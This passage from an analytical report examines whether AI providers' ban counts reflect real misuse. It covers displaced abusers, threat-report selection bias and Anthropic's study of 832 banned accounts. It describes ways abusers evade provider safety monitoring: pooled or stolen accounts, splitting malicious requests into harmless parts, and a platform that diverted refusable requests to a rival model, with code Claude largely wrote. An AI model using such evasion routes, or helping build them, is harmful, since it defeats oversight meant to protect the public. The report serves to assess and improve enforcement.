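| Drug markets, November 2014 | Sales fell, then passed the old level | Buyers relied on fewer dealers | About 9 weeks |
| r/The_Donald | Posts down 55% at the move, 10% over 120 days | Twice as many posts per person; more toxic on one measure | Partial within 120 days |
| r/Incels | Posts down 73% at the move, up 15% over 120 days | Nine times as many posts per person | Within 120 days, by raw total |
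| Parler, 2021 | Almost no change | Moved to other fringe sites | Immediate |
| Facebook hate organisations | Unknown outside Facebook | Closest followers more hateful at first | Hateful views still lower after two months |

A count taken only on the original service would have been most wrong for Parler and the two Reddit groups, where it would have fallen to nearly zero while much of the activity continued elsewhere. For the booters and the drug markets, the count would have correctly shown a fall during the first six to ten weeks, but exaggerated its size. After that, total activity was back at or above its old level, while the count on the closed sites would still have been zero.

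The count would have been a fair guide where people took part casually and had no strong reason to look for a substitute. That fits the influencers' audiences, the British newcomers whom the police adverts deterred, and probably the outer followers of the hate organisations. It suggests that a provider's falling ban count is more reliable when most of the people who left were experimenting than when they were earning money.

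Anthropic's half-yearly ban totals would hide most of these effects. A 32 percent fall lasting ten weeks lowers a 26-week total by only about 12 percent, and a fall of 20 to 40 percent lasting six weeks lowers it by 5 to 9 percent. A provider would need weekly figures to see such falls clearly.

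## Where banned abusers of AI go and how they avoid being counted

Someone banned by an AI provider can open another account, use someone else's, switch to a rival provider, or run a model on their own computers. Provider reports from 2025 and 2026 contain examples of all four, so premise 2 is true of at least some abusers. Their number is much harder to estimate, because the reports cover only people whom a provider noticed coming back or moving on.

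These routes also distort the counts differently. An abuser who returns can raise the ban total, while one who switches to an open-weight model no longer adds to it.

### Opening new accounts

In May 2026, an Anthropic safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm, but it banned the accounts behind the platform and worked with partners to take down the network that carried its traffic.

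The operator returned within days, about as quickly as the booter sites seized in May 2023. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

Replacement accounts inflate the ban total because one abuser can be banned many times. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's reasoning through two pools of fraudulent accounts. Banning the first pool added nearly 5,000 accounts to the total, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

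An abuser who returns unrecognised also looks like a newcomer. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts without recognising that 300 belong to people it has banned before, it will overestimate how many new abusers are arriving. It may conclude that abuse is growing when the same people are coming back.

Counts of operations have the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had again disrupted "Stop News", an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. A tally of disruptions would count this single group each time it was caught.

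Abusers who return after a ban aren't necessarily harder to catch. The Bangladeshi operator used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern that is recognisable from any account. Anthropic expected him to try again and built detection around how the operation behaved. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for people who behave the same way on new accounts.

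### Stolen and resold access

Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, which works like a password and charges usage to the business. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only keys stolen from other organisations. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

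In both cases, the activity appeared to come from the customers who owned the keys. Anthropic lists this "cover" as a benefit of stolen keys, along with resale value and free computing. It says the thieves took the keys from customers and never broke into its own systems.

Stolen keys can make the ban count too low or too high. The thief may have no account to ban, so if the provider only cancels the key, the total may not change. If it closes the customer's account instead, the total rises by one, but the banned customer is the victim of the theft. A successful appeal would then add to the count of mistaken bans. Some of the 42,000 appeals Anthropic granted in the first half of 2026 may have had this cause, but the company doesn't publish the reasons for them.

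Other abusers share access or buy it from resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes a trade in premium access to AI models, with tools that register accounts automatically and combine accounts from several providers. One China-linked group, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used such tools to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google warns that pooling can hide an individual's pattern of use from safety monitoring. It also saw a China-linked group try a tool that signs up for premium accounts and cancels them immediately, which helps the group avoid bans and may keep those accounts out of ban totals.

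When resellers pool customers on shared accounts, accounts correspond even less closely to individual people. If a provider bans one of these accounts, the customers may lose access only until the reseller opens another.

Resellers also weaken premise 1. A fraudster who buys access from a reseller needs no more skill than the customer of a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service), because the reseller gets past the provider's checks for him. If resellers are cheap and easy to find, bans may not keep unskilled abusers out for much longer than skilled ones.

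Even people who buy access to an AI model may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Anyone who estimated misuse of Claude from such advertisements would have counted people who weren't using Claude.

Misuse of Claude can also grow without any abuser choosing to move to it. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's model, Kimi, when he asked it to judge from surveillance footage whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

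It is unclear how much resold access lowers the detection rate. A reseller's customers are hard to tell apart while it operates, but a provider that finds the reseller may find many of them at once. A single blocked request led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of researchers. The detection rate for such customers may stay near zero for months and then jump.

### Using several providers

Abusers often use several companies' models for one operation. The people behind one network of more than 20 fake dating apps used Claude to write messages from over 4,700 invented personas, another company's small model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. Anthropic estimates that the Claude personas alone talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

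In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z". In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI then linked to the same actor. Without that link, the two reports would appear to describe different abusers.

Abusers can use several models without having been displaced from any of them. The dating network gave each model a different job, and there is no sign that a ban forced it to do so. OpenAI also banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and had asked it about further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead, but they were considering another model before they lost their accounts.

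The evidence that abusers move to other models is better when refusals prompt the move. The operators of the chikungunya platform built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Before releasing a new version, they ran a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude.

A blocked request had first alerted Anthropic. Once the platform diverted such requests, Anthropic no longer received the ones most likely to raise an alarm, and the work that still reached Claude looked more harmless. Anthropic's count of blocked requests would fall even if the researchers wanted just as much dangerous help as before. This is direct evidence for premise 3, though from one platform. The diversion did not hide everything, since Claude had written much of the code for it after the developers said the aim was to avoid excessive refusals.

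Anthropic observed a similar move by Zhipu, the Chinese developer it accuses of copying Claude's reasoning. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When Fable's safeguards interfered, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

A refusal can also leave an operation's plans largely intact. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. This case would look like a success in a count of refused requests.

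Providers can catch abusers who switch services or use several by sharing what they know about them. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its service, Anthropic found someone in Kenya using Claude to mass-produce political posts that looked spontaneous. But a provider can only pass on tips about people it has already identified, so sharing helps less with people nobody has caught yet.

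### Switching to open-weight models

Bans have no effect on a model that abusers run themselves. Anthropic banned a consultant in Mali who was using Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The ban added one to Anthropic's total and stopped Claude from helping with further design, but it didn't affect the main source of harm, the platform, which ran on local models.

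Some abusers were running local models before any ban, so a ban removes only one of their tools. A Chinese military researcher used a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. The Chinese law enforcement campaign that OpenAI described also relied on locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones.

If abusers move to open-weight models, AI providers' counts of abusers fall by more than the actual number does, because the companies can no longer detect those who left. Police and the targets of attacks may still notice them, but usually without knowing which model they used.

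Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have closed the gap with the best commercial ones. If that is right, a ban hinders a hacker little. Yet criminals still work hard to get commercial models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released, all of which failed. The group may have wanted abilities that open-weight models lacked, but stolen keys are also attractive partly because somebody else pays for the computing.

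Investigators may not be able to tell which model attackers used, even when an attack clearly involved AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that criminals planned to attack many targets at once through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and write the attack code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it didn't believe the model was Gemini.

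Google worked with the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Google's record of Gemini abuse would not include the case, and another company would have counted it only if that company had noticed the criminals on its service. If they used an open-weight model, no provider could have counted them. There is no evidence that anyone had banned these criminals, so the case shows that misuse can go uncounted but not that banned abusers move elsewhere.

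This way of spotting AI also depends on attackers leaving traces of it. OpenAI found that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI. Google would find it harder to spot AI-written code if criminals cleaned it up in the same way.

### Explaining the rise in AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September in its warning *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC said attackers were working faster, at larger scale and at lower cost because they were using ready-made hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and illegal resellers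 are two of the routes that banned abusers could take.

Anthropic expanded its systems for catching rule-breakers in August and September, shortly before or during the start of the rise, so the timing would fit displacement. However, displacement alone would not increase the number of attacks. If a thousand hackers move from Claude to an open-weight model and work as before, the number of AI-assisted attacks stays the same. Attacks rise only if the new tool lets them do more, perhaps because it refuses less often, or if something else is happening as well.

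Alternatively, new people may have taken up hacking. The NCSC forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI tools were highly likely to let more state and non-state groups break into computer systems. Anthropic has also found that hackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to work across every stage of an attack. But some of the recent attackers aren't newcomers. Martin notes an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the framework getting the most attention.

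Alternatively, existing attackers may be doing more because their tools have become cheaper. The NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Experienced groups may also have started using AI with open-weight models, without ever having used a service that could ban them.

Part of the rise could come from better recognition. The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy on a network and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. An attacker whom AI companies can't see may therefore be unusually easy for a victim's security team to spot.

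These explanations predict different patterns in the data.

| Explanation | Number of attacking groups | Attacks per group | Links to banned accounts | When the rise starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned abusers moved | No change | Higher only if the new tool allows more | Many | Soon after bans |
| New people took up hacking | Higher | Little change | Few | As tools spread |
| Existing AI users got cheaper tools | No change | Higher | Few | As tools get cheaper |
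| Experienced groups adopted AI | No change | Probably higher | Almost none | As tools spread |
| Victims recognised AI more often | No change | No change | No particular pattern | When detection improves |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it matters how much each contributes. Companies that investigate break-ins could group attacks by the attackers' equipment and habits, which would show whether there are more attackers or the same ones are busier. Weekly ban figures, broken down by type of abuse, would help establish timing. If a provider tightened its checks on hacking but not on fraud, displacement should increase hacking elsewhere more than fraud.

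The best evidence of where banned abusers go would come from matching later attackers with banned accounts. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 hackers, and investigators later identify 400 attackers who have just started using open-weight models and link 60 of them to the banned accounts. If their method finds only 30% of the true matches, about 200 of the 400 had been banned. The number falls to about 100 if the method finds 60% of the matches, and rises to all 400 if it finds only 15%.

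The investigators therefore need to know how many matches they miss. Police could help by searching arrested attackers' computers for old AI accounts and checking how many of those accounts the matching had found. This test could make the matching look better than it is, because arrested attackers may be more careless than the rest. Providers would also need a way to share details of banned accounts without exposing innocent customers.

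If newcomers start with open-weight models, total misuse can grow while every provider's ban count falls, even if no banned abuser moves elsewhere. Whether banned abusers move matters more for judging enforcement than for interpreting ban counts, because only displacement reduces the benefit of the bans themselves.

### When displacement is still a gain

Forcing abusers onto worse tools can reduce harm even if none of them quits. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of high-risk work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

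Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards there, and it couldn't know what the researcher did with other companies' models. Its reasoning is still plausible because neither model could do biology research at an expert level. The gain is likely to be smaller for tasks that weaker models already do well, such as writing scam messages.

Displacement can also make abuse riskier and more expensive. Abusers who buy access from a reseller have to trust a criminal business, and customers of the fake Claude service got the wrong model and lost their login details. Abusers who run a model themselves have to pay for the computing. If the added risk and expense make an operation unprofitable, some displaced abusers will give up.

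When providers push abusers away, they can no longer watch them. Suppose an operation does ten units of harm a month with a commercial model and six with a weaker one on its own computers. Moving cuts its monthly harm by 40 percent. But if the provider would have found the operation after two months and shut it down for good, staying would have limited the total harm to 20 units. On its own computers, the operation passes that total in the fourth month, and no provider can shut it down.

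The bird flu researcher moved to a weaker model on the same service, which limited the uplift and let Anthropic keep reading the conversations. Anthropic could not have seen the abuse if the researcher had switched to an open-weight model.

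## What provider threat reports show about skill and harm

Premise 4 holds that the abusers who remain after enforcement cause a large share of the harm. Testing this would require knowing how much harm each kind of abuser does, including those who are never caught. Threat reports are the fullest public accounts of what individual abusers can do and the damage that follows, but each covers only a few operations chosen by the provider.

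### How a case gets into a threat report

A case appears in a threat report if the provider notices the abuser, learns enough to describe the operation, and decides to publish it. Providers sometimes notice abusers by luck. Anthropic first identified an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. One Cambodian scam network sent an unsolicited text to an OpenAI investigator, who saw how its fake investors talked to one another on WhatsApp.

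Suppose a service hosts 900 simple operations and 100 complex ones. The provider detects half of the simple ones and a tenth of the complex ones, or 450 and 10. It writes up one in 50 of the simple cases it detected, because they are much alike, and half of the complex ones. Its report describes nine simple operations and five complex ones. Complex operations make up 10 percent of everything on the service, 2 percent of what the provider detected, and 36 percent of what it published. The mix in the report is a poor guide to the mix on the service because the provider misses more of the complex operations but publishes a larger share of those it detects.

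Anthropic picked its September 2026 cases for being notable and novel, which skews them towards complex operations. OpenAI also acknowledges that the part of its October 2025 report on users linked to the Chinese government covers a selection of its disruptions, and calls it a "limited snapshot".

Providers also see the preparation of an operation better than its results. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT's records alone would have shown only part of the campaign's output.

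Providers also find more cases when they spend more on detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes Anthropic's ban totals in an index of AI incidents and acknowledges that such figures reflect investment in safety tools. It concludes that incidents are falling relative to AI use, and argues that better detection doesn't undermine this conclusion because it inflates the index and makes the fall look smaller than it is. That argument holds only while detection keeps improving. If abusers learn to hide faster than providers learn to find them, the index will be too low, and some of the apparent fall may be uncounted misuse.

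### OpenAI's claim that abusers gain speed

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that abusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models. If that is right, AI helps abusers only modestly, and the skilled abusers who remain on a service do much of their harm without it.

The evidence on hacking came from three groups of banned accounts. A Russian-speaking developer wanted software to steal passwords and control other people's computers. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, so the developer asked for components that could have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. A Korean-language group worked on malware and phishing emails. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails in several languages and debugged its tools. OpenAI found no evidence in any of these cases that ChatGPT had supplied anything beyond what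 was already public.

The threat reports compare a model's help with everything that is public, not with what these particular people could have done alone. Instructions for stealing browser passwords are public, but many people couldn't turn them into a working program. If ChatGPT writes the program for one of them, the technique isn't new, but one more person can steal passwords. OpenAI judged the Chinese-language group technically competent but unsophisticated. Its members discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic and then used a single fixed key.

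OpenAI also couldn't verify what any of the three did outside its platform. A request to fix networking code looks the same whether the code ends up in a company's product or an attack. An abuser who gained a new ability by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests would be among the hardest to catch, so OpenAI's report is especially likely to miss the cases that could disprove its claim. The claim is good evidence about the people OpenAI caught, most of whom made fairly ordinary requests.

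Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report drew its data on AI-assisted malware from accounts that Anthropic had banned. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, most of that malware work followed well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. The abusers Anthropic caught therefore behaved much like those OpenAI caught, which seems to support OpenAI, but the same objection applies to this data.

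OpenAI made its claim just as its models were improving quickly at hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* covers the company's announcement that their score on hacking challenges had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. In its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wrote that malicious actors were using AI to lower barriers to entry and increase sophistication. A finding about abusers in the summer of 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to abusers a year later.

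Google's descriptions changed over the same period. In the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported productivity gains in tasks such as researching targets and writing malware. By May 2026 it had found the AI-assisted zero-day attack, the first it had identified. Townsend (2026) covered Google's September findings under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, while The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* interpreted the same findings to mean that the current advantage comes from efficiency.

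An attacker who works faster can reach more victims without gaining any new ability. A gang that cuts the time it needs for each break-in from a week to a day can attack seven times as many organisations. The security news site CyberInsider describes one criminal in Google's September report who took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using a team of AI agents.

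Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that the attacks are familiar. None of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and the attackers mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic argues that AI has reduced the effort each attack takes while leaving the possible gain about the same, so attackers now have reason to pursue targets that were once not worth the effort. So even if AI makes attackers faster rather than more capable, that is a poor reason to expect little extra harm.

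### What it means to find no misuse

Anthropic's September report also found no malicious cyber activity on the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The only abuse case in the report that involved either model was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

The safeguards on those models may have stopped hackers from getting anything useful, as Anthropic believes. Or hackers may have preferred older models because they were cheaper or refused less, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable's safeguards got in their way. A few abusers may also have used the strongest models without anyone noticing.

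A finding of no misuse is stronger evidence when the provider's detection rate is higher. Suppose 20 hackers misused these models and the provider had a 10 percent chance of catching each one independently. The chance of catching none would be 12 percent, so a report of no misuse wouldn't be very surprising. With a 50 percent chance of catching each, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. Anthropic doesn't publish its detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is. Investigators probably watch the strongest models most closely, which makes a finding of no misuse more informative for those models than for an older one.

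### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the best attempt so far to go beyond case studies. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated systems and threat intelligence team found them. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

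The 832 were only some of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned for such misuse that year. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to match it to the catalogue, which is a reasonable rule for a study of techniques. But someone who spends three weeks inside a company's network leaves far more to analyse than someone whom a classifier catches after two messages. The sample therefore probably leaves out many clumsy abusers whom Anthropic caught early, along with everyone it never caught.

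The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. If one hacker held five of the 832 accounts, that person may count as five actors.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, efforts to avoid detection |
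| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of helping with the harm, and access through the API or a coding tool such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0–30 | Real or potential damage, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Security specialists often multiply such factors, so an attack with no victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues added them together instead, to identify cases that deserve attention even when one factor is missing. Someone who builds working malware but hasn't yet used it still gets a substantial score. So does an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while playing with a coding tool. The researchers say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

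That choice suits a company deciding whom to investigate, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm. Only the 30 points for impact depend on damage, and they include damage that might have happened. A hacker with a capable model and obvious bad intentions could outscore another who had robbed someone.

### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the study's first six months to 56.1 percent in the second six. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to run more sophisticated operations.

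The higher-risk share of accounts can rise even when the number of higher-risk accounts doesn't. Suppose a provider studies 500 accounts in the first half-year, of which 167 are higher-risk and 333 are low-risk. In the second half-year it again finds 167 higher-risk accounts, but only 131 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises from 33 to 56 percent. This is selection, as in the two-group model, and an outsider could easily mistake it for a worsening threat.

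The number of accounts in each half would show whether this happened, but Guru and colleagues give only the shares. They cite the rising percentage to support one of their headline findings, that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing.

The published total of 832 accounts limits the possibilities. If each half had the same number of higher-risk accounts, 175, then the first half had about 521 accounts and the second about 311, and the number of low-risk accounts fell by about 61 percent. If the two halves were the same size, the number of higher-risk accounts rose from about 139 to 233.

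Verizon's report used the first eleven months of the data, which included 793 accounts, or an average of 72 a month. The twelfth month seems to have added only 39. If each of the first eleven months had the average number, there were roughly 433 accounts in the first six months and 400 in the last six, and the number of higher-risk accounts rose from about 145 to 224. On those figures, selection alone doesn't explain the increase. But the months may have differed, and Anthropic may still have been investigating some of the latest cases when it compiled the data.

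Even a real rise in the number of higher-risk accounts could have several causes.

| Explanation | Low-risk accounts in the sample | Higher-risk accounts in the sample | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk abusers left, or Anthropic banned them too early to study them | Fewer | No change | Total cyber bans fall if they left, but not if Anthropic only caught them sooner |
| Anthropic got better at catching dangerous abusers | No change | More | Newly caught abusers had been active for longer before the ban |
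| Abusers turned to riskier work | Fewer, unless newcomers replace them | More | People of the same skill ask for more help inside victims' networks |
| Stronger models or tools raised the scores | Fewer | More | The rise shrinks if every account gets the same vulnerability points |

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they argue that behaviour also changed because abusers moved from preparing attacks towards carrying them out. Between the two halves, instances of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a network, rose by 8.9 percent, and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12 percent, and phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

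Selection could produce the same pattern. People who only want help with a phishing email or simple malware are likely to be low-risk, and when they leave, work inside networks makes up a larger share of the remaining misuse. The researchers also saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations, though they don't say how many. Losing low-risk accounts wouldn't increase their number, so this is better evidence of a real shift.

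In other ways behaviour hardly changed. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques and the mix of attack stages stayed about the same. Lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network, was the clearest marker of high risk, but only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it. If each half had the same number of accounts and all 54 were in the second, they would make up 13 percent of that half, too few to explain on their own the rise of almost 23 points in the share of higher-risk accounts.

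The score may have moved for reasons that have little to do with technique. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, and the vulnerability score includes a model's ability to help, so the same request could score higher in February than in the previous April. That would be a real increase in danger, because the same person can do more damage with a stronger model, but it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's remaining abusers were more skilled. Separate half-year averages for the three parts of the score would help to show why it moved, but Guru and colleagues don't publish them.

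### Whether AI makes skill matter less

The argument about ban counts divides abusers into skilled and unskilled, a division that AI may be making obsolete. Guru and colleagues found that an account's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of its risk score, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. If beginners using Claude are nearly as dangerous as experts using it, enforcement that removes beginners also removes a lot of harm, which weakens premise 4.

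The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Claude graded technical skill from each person's prompts and tool use, and errors in such grades weaken any correlation. If only half of the variation in the grades reflected real skill, the true correlation would be about 0.40. Guru and colleagues also report that the top six accounts stay in the same order when skill is left out of the score. But skill is just one item within a 35-point part of the total, so removing it couldn't have changed most rankings much.

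The larger problem is that the sample includes only abusers who were caught. Suppose there are 1,000 skilled and 1,000 unskilled abusers, and half of each group does serious harm, so skill and harm are unrelated. The provider catches half of all the unskilled abusers. Among the skilled, it catches 20 percent of those doing serious harm, because analysts concentrate on them, and 5 percent of the rest. Its records then include 100 skilled abusers who do serious harm and 25 who do not, so skilled abusers look much more dangerous than unskilled ones. If the harmful skilled abusers were instead the best at hiding, and the two rates were reversed, only one in five skilled abusers on record would be doing serious harm, compared with half of the unskilled. The correlation in the whole population could therefore be stronger or weaker than 0.28.

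Case studies partly support the idea that AI supplies the skill. Anthropic's September 2026 report titles one trend "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and argues that AI has closed most of the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. One example is the hacktivist who worked from stolen API keys. This one person also built a search engine that combined stolen data with tens of millions of older records, so that anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

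Another of its cases is more ambiguous. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and ran a round-the-clock programme to find unknown software flaws. One line of that work found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so that student is a poor example of an amateur.

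A French-speaking criminal who used the name "frkoo" is a more useful case for testing the argument. Anthropic suspects frkoo was an affiliate of ShinyHunters. frkoo was good at doing damage, and downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for passwords that developers had left inside, and used the results to break into companies. But frkoo was careless about hiding, and exposed the address of one of the operation's servers and uploaded something to a public website from inside a victim's network.

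If AI mostly creates abusers like frkoo, ban counts become a better guide to harm, because the dangerous abusers are easy for a provider to catch. In one version of the two-group model, harm rose while bans fell only because the newly skilled abusers had also learned to hide.

AI helps abusers hide, but mostly from their victims' defences rather than from the AI company. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 84 percent of accounts had asked for help with evading defences such as antivirus software. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had agents that rebuilt its malware each time a security product recognised it, until none did. This hides the malware on the victim's computer, but Anthropic can still read the conversation in which someone asks for it. To hide from Anthropic, an abuser needs false identities or stolen keys, which they can buy.

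Evidence also suggests that a skill gap remains, though not in technical knowledge. Of the 832 accounts, the one with the highest risk score, 100 out of 100, belonged to a group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 and considers state-sponsored. The group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The account used Claude for 30 techniques, about twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more.

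The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it carry out the stages of a break-in by itself, while people chose the targets and controlled the final theft of data. Guru and colleagues concluded that the ability to organise AI agents now separates the most dangerous abusers from the rest.

This fits premise 3. A system that looks for accounts using an unusually wide range of hacking techniques would have ranked this group alongside many lesser ones. Anthropic has responded by looking for signs of agents completing several steps without human help. If the new detection works, the next study will probably contain more high-risk accounts, again partly because of better detection.

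The skill gap may not last. Anthropic says free frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling. An operation's degree of automation is also a poor measure of its harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the September report.

### Simple abuse on a large scale

Unskilled people can also do great harm without AI making them more skilled. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that most scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation. A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used it to write fraudulent messages, organise schedules, and allocate desks and dormitory places. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned accounts linked to scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet who were running fake romances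 and investments and pretending to be the police.

Their methods are old, but they reach a lot of people. The dating-app network described earlier didn't need clever messages to do so.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that its case studies leave out a lot of simple fraud. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to recognise scams millions of times a month, which it estimates is up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers would be using it at least 600,000 times a month. One scammer may account for thousands of those uses, and the estimate depends on OpenAI recognising scam use. But fraud on that scale can't have come only from the few networks that the report describes.

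Fraud and hacking are difficult to compare because the amounts are uncertain. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking hacker stole 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. A romance scam taking $5,000 a day, consistent with the "thousands" the Date Bait scammers mentioned, would need 300 to 500 days to match that sum. The hacker may never have been paid, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. Even so, a few dozen mid-sized scam networks could take as much money in a year as a large extortion gang demands.

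Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on how much more harm a skilled abuser does. The two-group model starts with 19 unskilled abusers for every skilled one, so the skilled cause half the harm if each does 19 times as much as an unskilled abuser. The model assumes 50 times as much. That may be too low for hackers who break into suppliers that serve thousands of companies, but it is probably far too high for romance scams, because a skilled scammer still has to persuade victims one at a time.

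The same problem appears with sexual abuse imagery, whose harm can't be expressed in dollars. Most of Anthropic's recent reports to NCMEC came from hash matching, which detects images that are already catalogued, and uploading one takes no skill. Someone with a photograph of a classmate and an image generator that doesn't refuse can make a fake nude in a minute. The victim's distress doesn't depend on the maker's technical skill.

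Influence operations can also be skilfully organised without doing much harm. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to run about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most drew little visible response from real readers. The Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic also used one account, but had a radio station, and local news outlets carried the content. Anthropic placed the first operation in Category Two and the second in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far propaganda spreads beyond where it started.

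Even these ratings depend on information from outside the company. In 2024 OpenAI put the "Stop News" operation in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add their own content. OpenAI then revised its rating.

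## Estimating the misuse that providers do not see

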